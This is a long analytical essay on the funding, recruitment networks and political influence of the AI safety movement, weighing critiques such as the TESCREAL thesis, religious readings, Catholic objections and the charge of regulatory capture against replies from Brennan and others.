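Coefficient Giving has given more than $8 billion since 2014, according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). Much of this money paid for work unrelated to transhumanism. In the organisation's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger credits its health grants with saving over 100,000 lives and its animal welfare grants with improving the lives of more than 3 billion farm animals.

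The share for AI safety is harder to establish. Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving* repeats a LessWrong analysis that put AI safety grants up to 2024 at $336 million, or 12% of the $2.8 billion total. The analysis probably missed many grants. If its total were complete, Coefficient would have had to give about $4 billion in 2026 to reach the Associated Press total. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest for people seeking grants, estimates that Coefficient gave $400 million to AI safety in 2025, or about two fifths of its giving that year.

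The digest forecasts another $1 billion for AI safety in 2026. The three figures total about $1.7 billion, roughly a fifth of the $8 billion. This estimate is very rough, and the 2026 figure may be too high, since Berger warned in March that giving for AI might not increase dramatically this year.

The digest's figures for the whole field, many of them also guesses, are these:

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
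|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1,000 million |
| Longview Philanthropy, which advises rich donors | $60 million | $350 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (Jaan Tallinn) | $35 million | $30 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |
| Smaller funders | $29 million | $50 million |

On these figures, ignoring some double counting, Coefficient supplied 72% of the field's philanthropic money in 2025 and will supply 56% in 2026. As the field becomes less dependent on Coefficient, it is becoming more dependent on the AI industry, because the OpenAI Foundation's wealth is mainly its stake in OpenAI.

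### One student's route into the field

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Ahmed and colleagues, begins with an imaginary computer science student at an American university. She joins a student society, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and follows arguments about AI on web forums. She becomes persuaded that she should work on the risks, so she takes a job building large language models and spends her free time reading forum papers on how to make them safer. Programmes now exist to help students like her at each stage.

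The student society may have had a grant. *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of AI Safety*, a hostile essay from November 2022, describes "community building grants" for recruiting at leading universities. It also describes effective altruist groups that wrote AI safety courses and taught them at places such as Stanford.

A recent graduate might apply to MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), which pairs new researchers with experienced mentors. Berger recalls that in 2019 it was a side project of students connected with a Stanford group on existential risk, and Open Philanthropy gave them $250,000. The first cohort had five fellows, and the program had no permanent full-time staff. MATS now runs several cohorts a year, each of about 100 people, and accepts 4% to 7% of applicants.

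MATS reports that more than 80% of its former fellows work full-time in AI safety and security. This is good evidence that the field can employ them, but weaker evidence that MATS changed their careers. MATS rejects at least 93% of applicants, so it can choose people who are already determined to do this work, some of whom would have entered the field without it. Berger discloses that his wife joined the MATS staff in December 2025.

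The student could then work for an AI company, a non-profit such as METR, or a government. Berger says some of the people he tries to recruit could earn millions of dollars a year at AI companies. People often move among these employers. Paul Christiano left OpenAI and founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began as a project. He later became head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Transformer reported that he was married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient, which is also Transformer's main funder. She left Coefficient in 2025.

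Such a close network has practical advantages. Alex Altair, an independent researcher, told Transformer that hiring someone he already knew was much easier than checking a stranger. But a researcher whose funder, colleagues and friends share one view of the problem may hear few good objections to it. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, complains that Anthropic's leaders and sympathetic grantmakers have made mechanistic interpretability too fashionable. Researchers using this method try to work out what the parts of a neural network do. Some language-processing researchers add that newcomers to the method keep rediscovering existing techniques because they ignore mainstream conferences.

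The profession is still small. In September 2025 Stephen McAleese, a software engineer who writes on LessWrong, estimated that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and another 500 on policy and other non-technical work. For 2022 he estimated about 400 in all. He counted mainly the staff of organisations he could identify, so he probably missed some academics.

### FTX's year as a funder

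For most of 2022 the field had a second very large donor. In February Sam Bankman-Fried's charitable foundation launched the FTX Future Fund, which planned to give at least $100 million that year. By September it had committed about $160 million, though not all of it for AI. Its head was Nick Beckstead, who had earlier handled Open Philanthropy's largest grant to Bostrom's institute.

Some of the money reached people outside effective altruism. Shazeda Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that computer science professors used grants to buy themselves out of a term's teaching. She thought they saw the grants as ordinary research funding and did not ask about the donor's ideology. The fund also appeared as a sponsor of an AI safety workshop at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences.

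The Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November 2022, and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. Some recipients never received the money they expected, and others had to consider returning what they had received. Effective Ventures, the parent charity of several effective altruist organisations, later agreed to repay about $27 million, everything it had received from FTX in 2022. In 2024 a judge sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison for fraud.

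The community was "bigger than ever" in 2024, though Ahmed had wondered whether it might dissolve within a year. Open Philanthropy's fortune did not depend on FTX, and OpenAI released ChatGPT less than three weeks after the bankruptcy. The head of one animal charity told Pollard that effective altruists had learned not to rely too heavily on any single funder. They have had limited success applying that lesson in AI safety, given Coefficient's share of the money in 2025.

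### How Ahmed and colleagues studied the community

FTX's money also prompted the most detailed academic study of the field. Ahmed began it in 2022 at Princeton University with Klaudia Jaźwińska, Archana Ahlawat, Amy Winecoff and Mona Wang. As a graduate student at Berkeley, she had often met people with these ideas at AI events and thought them close-knit but marginal. She wanted to see what effect a sudden supply of money would have.

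The five researchers used a qualitative method based on the sociological idea of an epistemic culture, the habits by which a group decides what counts as knowledge. In the Overthink podcast interview *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed says they started with the Future Fund to find out who worked on AI safety. They then examined four places where the community recruits people and produces knowledge.

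The first was web forums and career advice. Most recruits had studied computing, engineering, mathematics or statistics, with some from physics and philosophy. They tended to read the same books, by Bostrom, William MacAskill and Toby Ord. Careers advisers then helped interested readers plan how to get a job. Ahmed often met people in effective altruist clothing who said they liked the community but disagreed with some of the ideas.

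Forecasts of AI progress made the work urgent. Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at Open Philanthropy, produced one of the best known in 2020. She estimated how much computing power it might take to train an AI that could transform the economy, using biological comparisons such as the computation a human brain performs while a child grows up. She then projected when someone could afford that much. Her median estimate was about 2050, which she revised to about 2040 two years later.

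The forecasts the funder paid for have not turned out to be alarmist so far. Berger writes that he kept expecting progress to slow down and that people who predicted AGI soon have been much more accurate than he was. New models have also passed tests sooner than most expert forecasters predicted. A critic can still object that these forecasts made the funder's own grants look more important, and that is a reason to check the method.

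The third subject was research papers. Ahmed describes people posting work on forums without peer review and building on one another's results very quickly. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) gives some evidence that this way of working can leave out independent checks. In its pilot study of ten alignment papers, none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external test of its main claim, though nine discussed their limitations properly. Because the sample was so small, the true share of papers with independent checks could be as high as 28%. The pilot covered only alignment papers, so it does not show whether other AI research is any better.

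Prize competitions were the last of the four. They can bring in outsiders, who need a good answer but no job or degree. In September 2022 the Future Fund offered up to $1.5 million to anyone who could greatly change its views on AI, but it collapsed before awarding the prizes. Open Philanthropy held a smaller contest on similar questions in 2023. Such contests are limited as a test of the community's beliefs because its members choose the questions and usually the judges.

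Ahmed and colleagues conclude that these activities reinforce one another and so sustain the epistemic community. For example, a forecast gives students a reason to change careers, and their papers then give the forums something new to discuss. The researchers expect the community to keep influencing public debate even when outsiders criticise it, because its members work in so many kinds of institution.

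The study explains well how the community reproduces itself, but cannot show that the community's beliefs about AI are wrong. Physicists and economists also have reading lists, prizes and informal networks. Ahmed partly accepts this, saying that the movement's new think tanks and polling organisations use such institutions "the way they have been designed to be used". Unlike most established sciences, though, AI safety has had few sources of money and few independent critics.

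### The gap between AI safety and AI ethics

Researchers in AI ethics, who study present harms such as discrimination, might have supplied some of that criticism from within computer science. Roytburg and Miller measured how often ethics and safety researchers work together. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used 216 keywords and a language model to pick out those on safety or ethics. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 people. Only 9.5% of these papers matched keywords from both fields.

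The main measure was homophily, the share of collaborations that join two people from the same field. Among authors with at least two papers, it was 83.1%, compared with the roughly 51% expected if safety and ethics specialists chose partners at random, given how many of each there were. Roytburg and Miller also shuffled the labels and rewired the network 1,000 times, and the randomised versions were rarely or never as divided as the real one.

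They then looked at the shortest chains of shared authors linking safety papers to ethics papers. About 320 papers, or 5%, carried more than 85% of these connections. When the researchers removed the 200 best-connected authors, homophily rose to 89.7%. The fields could therefore lose much of their contact if these authors changed jobs or interests.

The divide is real but probably less complete than the 83% figure suggests. Half of authors with two or more papers had used keywords from both fields, which means that many people at least write about both. Specialists in any subject also tend to work with each other, and comparing another pair of neighbouring fields would show whether this gap is unusually wide.

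Like Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review, the study probably counts a lot of ordinary engineering as safety research, and it leaves out forums and preprints. It found 9,634 authors who wrote only on safety, about 16 times McAleese's estimate of full-time technical staff. It is therefore better evidence about academic AI research than about the people Coefficient pays.

Roytburg and Miller trace the split partly to two complaints. Ethics researchers object that fear of extinction distracts from present harms, as they did in response to the 2023 pause letter. Some engineers answer that demands for "justice" are too vague to build into a system. Yet the two fields often have similar goals. Ethics researchers ask companies to explain automated decisions, and safety researchers try to discover how a model reaches its decisions.

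### Fellowships in Washington

Coefficient also funds careers in government. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which started in 2022 with Open Philanthropy's support, places people with technical knowledge in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. In October 2023 *Politico* reported that some of its fellows were working in offices that helped write AI policy, and presented them as part of a billionaire's network.

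In the discussion with Hendrix, Jacob Metcalf of the research institute Data & Society said that effective altruist and longtermist non-profits spent $10 million a year on congressional fellowships, and asked how many other views of AI this spending crowded out. He called the whole effort a "funnel" that drew scientists and policy staff into one ideology.

If a fellow costs $100,000 a year, $10 million pays for 100 fellows for a year, while Congress employs many thousands of people. But few congressional staff know much about AI, so 100 fellows could have influence far out of proportion to their number. Funding such fellows is common. Microsoft, Google and OpenAI have also helped pay for AI fellows in Congress, through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. The stronger objection is that a legislator may not know what a fellow's funder wants, and this applies to the companies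 at least as much as to Coefficient.

Berger's letter partly answers the charge of undue influence. He writes that Coefficient has no single theory of how to make AI go well, that it funds a range of approaches, and that he wants to avoid treating recipients "almost like subcontractors" who carry out the funder's plan. This may be true of individual grants, but a funder can influence a field without giving orders. If it pays for most of the jobs, ambitious people will learn what it likes, and those who disagree may never get started.

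The political results have been mixed. In *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, Frazier (2024) saw signs of the community's influence in a US Senate plan for AI, which mostly promoted innovation but had a section on guarding against risks. Later that year, California's governor vetoed a safety bill that the Center for AI Safety had helped to draft.

Under President Trump, ties to effective altruism became a liability. Olson (2026) describes sharp criticism from the White House in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*. Taylor Budowich, a former White House official, publicised a 2010 blog post in which Dario Amodei judged an adult's death to be perhaps two or three times worse than an infant's. Coefficient has not distanced itself from effective altruism, and its staff said at the time of the name change that the relationship would stay the same.

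### Anthropic's stock market debut

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, which were worth $112 billion at the offering price. That is about 14 times what Coefficient has given to all causes since 2014.

Anthropic plans to put 5% of its shares, about $75 billion at that valuation, into a public benefit fund. It also matches employees' donations of shares, and about half of its staff take part. Weinberg, in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, treats the resulting expense as a cost to investors. Moskovitz and Tuna invested early in Anthropic, but moved their stake to a non-profit in 2025 so they would not personally profit from it.

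Nobody knows how much of this money charities will receive. The $112 billion is a paper value that will change with the share price, and many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until next spring. The historian Benjamin Soskis told Pollard that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". Soskis still expects AI donors to move faster than earlier ones, because they believe the world is about to change. Dina (2026) points out in *Tech IPOs could deliver tens of billions to effective-altruist philanthropy* that Bankman-Fried had also promised a fortune that he then lost.

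It is also unclear what the donors will support. Charities that fight poverty or help animals are preparing to expand, and at least one co-founder plans to give to a government savings scheme for American children. Anthropic has suggested that its fund might help workers who lose their jobs to AI. But AI safety is such a small field that even a small share of the total would greatly increase its funding. If the founders gave only a tenth of what they have promised, and only a tenth of that went to AI safety, the field would get $1.1 billion, twice what all its philanthropic funders gave in 2025.

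Such gifts would worsen an old conflict of interest. Outside researchers are supposed to judge whether Anthropic's models are safe, but many could soon depend on donors whose wealth rises with Anthropic's share price. Donors can reduce the conflict by selling their shares first and giving through independent bodies, but the people running those bodies would still know where the money came from.

### The 2026 elections

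Anthropic says it will not use its public benefit fund for political donations, but in February 2026 the company itself gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, lead the group.

Its main opponent was Leading the Future, a super PAC, which can spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future wants one light set of national rules in place of stricter state laws. It reported raising $125 million in 2025, about six times Anthropic's gift. Its largest backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Meta planned to spend another $65 million, mainly on state elections.

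The side with the larger budget does not seem to have won. Democrats took both houses of Congress in November, and Transformer judged that groups favouring safety had done well while the industry's had done poorly. Transformer is not a neutral observer, because Coefficient is its main funder. It also found little sign that AI had decided votes outside some local contests, so the candidates the safety groups favoured may have won for other reasons. Strong AI laws are now more likely, but they will still need President Trump's signature.

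## The TESCREAL thesis and rival assessments of the movement's influence

The best-known general account of the movement's influence is a hostile paper published in the online journal *First Monday* in April 2024. In it, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that seven related ideologies drive the race to build AGI and descend from eugenics. Gebru founded DAIR, a research institute, after losing her job at Google. Torres belonged to the movement from 2009 to 2019 and worked as a research assistant on one of Ray Kurzweil's books. Other critics see the movement as a new religion, a billionaires' fantasy, a disguise for older aims, or a lobby that uses fear to win regulation.

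### The argument step by step

"TESCREAL" stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmism here means mainly Ben Goertzel's version, in which humans merge with machines, spread through space and re-engineer the universe. In Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres explains that the acronym began as a way to avoid repeatedly listing the ideologies in a draft, since Nick Bostrom alone had links to nearly all seven.

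The paper's argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Transhumanism grew out of early twentieth-century eugenics, and the other six ideologies grew out of transhumanism.
2. The same people belong to several of the seven groups.
3. The groups share values, including a high regard for measured intelligence and a belief that AGI will bring either paradise or extinction.
4. Rich people with these values have paid for the companies that build AGI and for the groups that warn about it.
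5. So these ideologies drive the race to build AGI, even though many people who work on it do not hold them.

In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Jaiswal (2025) writes that Gebru and Torres drew on the writings of leading figures, investigative reporting about money and organisations, and histories of eugenics.

### Descent from eugenics

The Victorian scientist Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" in 1883 for the improvement of human stock. Its supporters wanted "fit" people to have more children and "unfit" people to have fewer. California sterilised people against their will from 1909 to 1979, according to *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, Globaia's guide to Gebru and Torres's paper. Gebru and Torres call this the first wave of eugenics. In the second wave, which followed the arrival of genetic engineering, people hoped to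 improve human beings within a single generation.

Julian Huxley is transhumanism's link to the first wave of eugenics. He popularised the term "transhumanism" and was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. An article from the University of Fribourg describes him as a key figure at a 1962 London meeting on the future of biology, and concludes that transhumanism is "just eugenics in a new guise".

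The first half of the premise is therefore sound, but the second is weaker. Although transhumanists started LessWrong and worked out the main ideas of longtermism, effective altruism also came from philosophers such as Toby Ord whose first concern was poverty. Gebru conceded part of this at the Truthdig event, when she said the "real" part of the acronym, its last four letters, does not have to be transhumanist.

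An idea's origins also do not determine whether it is true or harmful today. Galton helped invent regression, the standard statistical method for measuring how one quantity changes with another, and nobody rejects it because of him. Transhumanists add that they want parents, not the state, to choose. Daily Maverick (2024) quotes Bostrom's warning about the "poor track record of centrally planned efforts to create better people". Torres replies that private choices would restrict freedom too.

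Gebru and Torres can accept the point about origins, because their moral case depends much more on a claim about the present than on Huxley. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* states that racism, ableism and other attitudes of the old eugenicists "remain widespread" in the movement to build AGI.

### Shared people and shared values

In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres first applies the word "TESCREAList" to someone who "endorses most or all of this bundle", and later to anyone "linked to more than one" of the ideologies. The second definition is far easier to meet, and would include an effective altruist who reads LessWrong and cares only about malaria.

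Bostrom passes even the strict test, and so do a few other leaders. Elon Musk and Sam Altman are less clear cases. Musk called William MacAskill's book on longtermism "a close match for my philosophy". Altman signed up with a company that hopes to preserve people's brains for uploading, but has questioned the "branding" of longtermism. These facts show sympathy with some of the ideas, but not membership. Nobody has surveyed a representative sample of people who build AGI. If a survey found that few of them, and few of the managers among them, accepted even two of the seven ideologies, the second premise would hold only for a few famous people.

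The evidence about values is mostly quotations and incidents. Besides writing the 1996 email, Bostrom listed among the existential risks the possibility that less intelligent people would have more children and make the species "less brainy". Several longtermists have approvingly cited Charles Murray, who is known for his claims about race and IQ. According to Carla Cremer, a former member, leaders of effective altruism tested a scoring system for members that deducted points for an IQ below 120, though this does not mean they adopted it.

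Torres said at the Truthdig event that once you start looking for discriminatory attitudes, "they sort of pop up everywhere". The weakness of this method is that a hostile reader searching thirty years of email lists and forum posts will find ugly remarks in most large groups of young men. A fair test would be to search the archives of another community, such as academic philosophers or ordinary programmers, in the same way. If the rates were similar, the remarks would be weak evidence about these ideologies in particular. Until someone makes this comparison, the evidence is strong against certain individuals but inconclusive about the communities.

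### Money and the motive for building AGI

The fourth premise is the best documented. Peter Thiel, Jaan Tallinn, Musk, Dustin Moskovitz and Sam Bankman-Fried were all early funders of DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. But lists of such payments need checking. In Globaia's timeline, Thiel's $1.6 million founded the Singularity Institute in 2000, though he first gave it money more than five years later. The timeline also labels a $5.16 million Open Philanthropy grant "xAI", after Musk's company, but the money went to the Center for AI Safety, whose director advises xAI.

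Torres has stated the conclusion more strongly over time. In the Truthdig essay, Torres accepts that Microsoft and Google "are of course driven by the profit motive", and presents the ideologies as the other part of the explanation. In *The Media Is Failing Us*, Torres (2026) writes that every major AI company in the race emerged directly from the movement, and that profit became a significant motive only after the release of ChatGPT in 2022.

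The stronger version is wrong about the dates, since Microsoft and Google had commercial reasons to invest in deep learning years before ChatGPT. It is also wrong about the companies. Meta grew out of a social network, and a Chinese hedge fund manager with no known tie to the movement founded DeepSeek, which says it wants to build AGI. Torres could answer that these firms copied the goal from OpenAI. That is plausible, but competition would then explain their behaviour better than belief does.

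New evidence supports the weaker version of the thesis. *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL* (Torres, 2026) quotes a New York Times profile in which Dario Amodei, in 2007, enthusiastically explains Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* to a friend at Princeton. Years before he worked at any AI company, he told the friend that AI could surpass the human brain within their lifetimes. Shane Legg's early interest in Kurzweil is similar. The ideologies help to explain why the founders of three companies aimed at AGI when most engineers thought that was a silly goal, but they explain much less of the spending since then.

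### Ozy Brennan's reply

The fullest answer to Torres is Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*. Brennan, who is sympathetic to effective altruism, accepts that the label can help outsiders. Eliezer Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delaying it will cause deaths. Yet both believe that human minds are not unique, that AI will largely decide the future, and that humanity's descendants should spread to the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look very similar to a medieval peasant because both believe in elections and free speech.

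But people can share the premises of a debate without sharing beliefs, and Brennan accuses Torres of treating anyone who accepts one idea as if they accepted all the others. This is a serious problem for the claim about AGI. If the bundle includes both people who want to build AGI and people who want governments to forbid it, you can't predict what someone will do from their belonging to it. Torres answers that both sides want the same posthuman future and disagree only about the odds of dying on the way. Yudkowsky has said that if enough people survived a war fought to prevent AGI, humanity would still have a chance of "reaching the stars someday". That supports the claim about a common vision, but a campaign for a worldwide ban still opposes the race to build AGI.

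Brennan also thinks that Torres mistakes thought experiments for plans. One example is a calculation by Bostrom. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the future could hold 10<sup>52</sup> lives. Cutting the risk of extinction by one billionth of one billionth of a percentage point, or 10<sup>-20</sup>, then saves:

0.01 × 10<sup>52</sup> × 10<sup>-20</sup> = 10<sup>30</sup> expected lives

Bostrom gives a smaller figure, a hundred billion billion (10<sup>20</sup>) lives, but both figures far exceed the world's current population. Torres asks what such people would not do to protect a future worth that much.

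Brennan replies that philosophers in the movement generally treat arguments from tiny probabilities as paradoxes to solve, and that people work on AI risk because they expect powerful AI soon. If AI has a 10% chance of killing all 8 billion people alive, reducing that chance to 9% saves 80 million expected lives without counting any future ones, so a person can put AI safety first without being a longtermist. Torres's worry still applies to anyone who accepts the larger calculation that includes future lives, and Brennan admits that members find it hard to say where they stop following such arguments and why.

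Brennan argues that the real dispute over climate change is about facts. Ord estimates a one in a thousand chance that climate change will cause extinction. A longtermist who accepted this estimate and thought AI harmless would want to do more about climate change than most governments do.

The rest of Brennan's essay attacks Torres's own politics. Torres has called for people "to slow down or completely halt further technological innovation". Brennan points out that for most of history only half of children lived to 15, while 96% do now. This is a good objection to Torres's programme, but it is irrelevant to who founded OpenAI or why. Brennan also doesn't discuss the history of eugenics, so the first premise goes unchallenged.

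### The case against AGI without the history

Gebru and Torres also make an argument that does not depend on their claims about ideology. Engineers test a product against the job it is meant to do, but a system meant to do everything has no defined job, so nobody can say which tests would show it is safe. Their example is Galactica, a model that Meta advertised in 2022 as able to summarise papers, solve mathematics problems and more. Meta withdrew the public demonstration after three days because users got it to produce confident nonsense. Gebru and Torres want developers to build systems with a stated purpose instead.

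Testers have a partial answer, because they can check a general system for particular dangers, such as help with making weapons. But they cannot list every danger in advance, as Yudkowsky has also said for twenty years.

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research*, likewise criticise the goal for its effect on research. They describe six traps that talk of AGI makes worse, beginning with an "illusion of consensus". OpenAI's charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, Goertzel by a program with its own thoughts and feelings, and the entrepreneur Peter Voss by the mental abilities of a well-educated person, so people who say they agree on the goal may mean different things by it. Margaret Mitchell, Gebru's co-author on language models, is among the paper's 16 authors. This line of criticism will probably outlast the TESCREAL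 acronym, because it does not depend on tracing the movement back to Huxley.

### Critical work in 2026

*Whose Safety?*, a November 2026 study by Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro, tries to measure what Gebru and Torres describe. Silva and Oduro used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences held between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total to 6.4%, overtaking ethics papers. Of 2,182 safety papers, only eight mentioned race, none named Black communities, and 11% mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of ethics papers.

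Silva and Oduro stated in advance which results would contradict them, which few critics of the movement have done. But they put each paper in only one class, defining ethics as research on harms such as discrimination, and safety as research on misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. A paper about racial bias would therefore nearly always count as ethics, whoever wrote it. Only 254 papers in the whole collection, less than 0.4%, focused on race, so computer scientists in general rarely write about it. Silva and Oduro say the omission of race from safety research is "not an accident" but reflects the field's roots, though an ordinary engineering education would explain it just as well.

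Their finding about company policies is harder to dismiss. They found that most AI companies' safety frameworks set thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control but not for racial discrimination, and they name NVIDIA and Cohere as exceptions.

In *Disabling Intelligences*, Quinn (2026) recommends a book of the same title that connects AI with the legacy of eugenics and rejects both hype and talk of doom. Torres is founding an "anti-TESCREAL institute" and hopes to influence the new Democratic members of Congress.

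Companies warn that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, but Torres's main argument is now that one aligned with the movement's values would also end the human species, by replacing it with posthumans. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres 2026) cites a post from October in which Musk described spreading superintelligence to the stars as a great success for "a biological bootloader", meaning humanity as the small program that starts a bigger one. Many transhumanists would answer that enhancement should be voluntary and that people who decline it can carry on as they are. This is limited reassurance, since fewer than half of respondents to the World Transhumanist Association's 2007 survey thought that humans and posthumans could share one society.

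### Religion in technical dress

Torres also calls the movement "a new, secular religion", with AGI as its god and frozen bodies waiting for resurrection. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, had already developed this comparison in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). Ancient Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writers felt trapped in a bad world and expected a perfect one to replace it, which they would enter in purified bodies. Geraci found the same pattern in Kurzweil and Hans Moravec, with mortal flesh as the bad world and uploaded minds as the new bodies. He thought such promises also helped roboticists win money and prestige.

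James Hughes, himself a transhumanist, used the comparison to identify errors in believers' thinking. In a chapter for Bostrom and Ćirković's 2008 book on global catastrophic risks, he distinguished believers who wait for a sudden rescue from those who try to build the better world themselves. Waiting tends to make people fatalistic, and some come to think that they alone can save everyone. But fear of catastrophe can also lead people to take practical precautions. His analysis is more useful than calling the movement a cult, because singularitarians can use it to check their own thinking for these errors.

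Some people who take AI seriously reject predictions that it will bring either heaven or hell. One is Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, who has spent decades celebrating technology. Gilman (2026) talks to him in *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition*, a title that refers to the attempt to create heaven on earth.

The best answer to the religious reading is that a forecast can sound like scripture and still be correct. Warnings about nuclear war, for example, also describe sudden fire and the end of the world. Brennan adds that atheists have openly looked for meaning in improving this world since at least the *Humanist Manifesto* of 1933, and sees nothing sinister in their doing so.

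How members treat failed predictions is a fairer test of the comparison with faith than their imagery. The comparison becomes much weaker if they give up beliefs when the evidence changes. Yudkowsky gave up his belief that a superintelligence would be good by nature, and his institute gave up on its own research programme. Forecasters in the movement have also been more successful lately than the sceptics who expected AI progress to slow. But Yudkowsky once predicted a singularity by 2025, and the date passed without greatly reducing anyone's confidence that it was near.

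### Catholic objections

The Catholic Church objects to transhumanism's goal itself, whatever its origins. In 2004 the International Theological Commission, which advises the Vatican, rejected engineering a superhuman with new spiritual faculties. In Catholic teaching the soul gives the body its human form, and since people do not make souls, no genetic change could produce a higher kind of person. In January 2025 a Vatican document on AI, *Antiqua et Nova*, warned that putting a human creation in the place of God is idolatry. Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), to protecting the human person in the age of AI.

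Fukuyama's defence of human nature is similar but secular. The Catholic version has a firmer foundation for believers but none for anyone else. A transhumanist can reply that the Church accepts vaccines and heart valves, and that longer life or better memory does not require a new kind of soul. Christian thought is also part of transhumanism's history. The Jesuit Pierre Teilhard de Chardin imagined humanity evolving towards a final union he called the Omega Point, and Huxley wrote the introduction to the English edition of his main book. In 1962 the Vatican warned readers about Teilhard's work.

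No experiment could refute a doctrine about the soul, but Catholic critics also fear that a society which enhances people will value the weak less, and evidence could test that fear. It would be much less plausible if countries where parents already select embryos treated disabled people at least as well as other countries do.

### "More Everything Forever" and the alchemists

In *More Everything Forever* (2025), the astrophysicist and science writer Adam Becker criticises the movement's forecasts more than its origins. Science News' *Tech billionaires’ vision of an AI-dominated future is flawed — and dangerous* summarises his view of endless growth through AI and space settlement as "implausible and morally fraught". Kritik Bakis' *Adam Becker; The Mad Religion of Technological Salvation* quotes his explanation that these ideas appeal because space lets people ignore scarce resources, longtermism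 lets them ignore conventional morality, and the singularity lets them ignore death.

Physics supports Becker's argument against endless growth. Humanity uses energy at a rate of about 20 trillion watts. If that rose by 3% a year, it would equal the Sun's entire output in a little over 1,000 years. "Boundless expansion" could therefore never be carried out, though a transhumanist can give up the idea and still want a longer life.

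Karpf, in *Book Review*, calls the book a "serious treatment of unserious ideas" and would happily assign it to students. *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology* (Farrell, 2025) compares the movement to Renaissance alchemists, who also promised wealth and eternal youth. The emperor Rudolf II wasted his realm's money on their search for the philosopher's stone, which Farrell likens to AGI.

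Unlike the alchemists, who never made gold, AI companies sell systems that work. AI's great progress since Becker's book appeared has weakened the sceptical case about AGI much more than the one about cities on Mars or uploaded minds. Rudolf also employed Johannes Kepler, who worked out the laws of planetary motion, so a patron with foolish hopes can still pay for good science. Becker would be wrong if AI did what he thinks it cannot, such as greatly extending the human lifespan. He may still be right that billionaires should not choose everyone's future, since that objection gets stronger if the technology works.

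### Effective altruism as a disguise

Gleiberman describes techniques she thinks made the "Trojan horse" effective. One is inoculation, admitting a weakness first, in this case the dangers of AI, so that later criticism has less force. Another is what Alfred Nordmann, who had been rapporteur of the European group on converging technologies, called speculative ethics. A writer begins with "if this happened" and slides into "so we must prepare now", and money goes to an imagined problem instead of a real one.

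Gleiberman also argues that transhumanists contradict themselves when they say both that AGI is inevitable and that failing to build it would be a disaster. If AGI is inevitable, nobody needs to worry about failing to build it. She quotes Nate Soares, who wrote in 2018 that never building AGI would be a tragedy "comparable (on an astronomical scale)" to AGI wiping people out. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* makes the related complaint that a "veneer of inevitability" gives governments an excuse to do nothing.

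Since Gleiberman wrote in April 2023, some of her subjects have acted in ways she did not expect. Soares now campaigns for a worldwide halt, and the Future of Life Institute wants governments to prohibit superintelligence. Soares probably still regrets the future he would be giving up, but someone using safety as a cover would be unlikely to call for the project to be shut down. Most of Coefficient Giving's grants have gone to causes other than AI safety, which also counts against her account because that would be a lot of money to spend on a disguise.

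Her account fits Bostrom much better, since he still thinks it would be a huge tragedy if nobody ever built machine intelligence. The stronger charge would be confirmed if the founders of effective altruism had described poverty work as bait in private messages. Continued large grants for global health where they attract no recruits or publicity would be evidence against it.

### The charge of selling fear

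Critics in industry and the White House have attacked the movement from the opposite side. In October 2023 Andrew Ng accused large technology companies of promoting fear of extinction to get rules that would hurt their competitors. Two years later David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning an attempt to get the government to write rules that suit the company.

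The charge has some basis. Anthropic supported California's 2025 law on advanced AI and has since paid for political campaigns in favour of AI safeguards. Large companies can also afford lawyers that small ones cannot. But the law puts its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so it spares most of the start-ups that Sacks wanted to protect. The warnings are also older than the companies. Yudkowsky had no product to sell in 2001, and his institute's proposals would destroy the businesses of Anthropic and its competitors.

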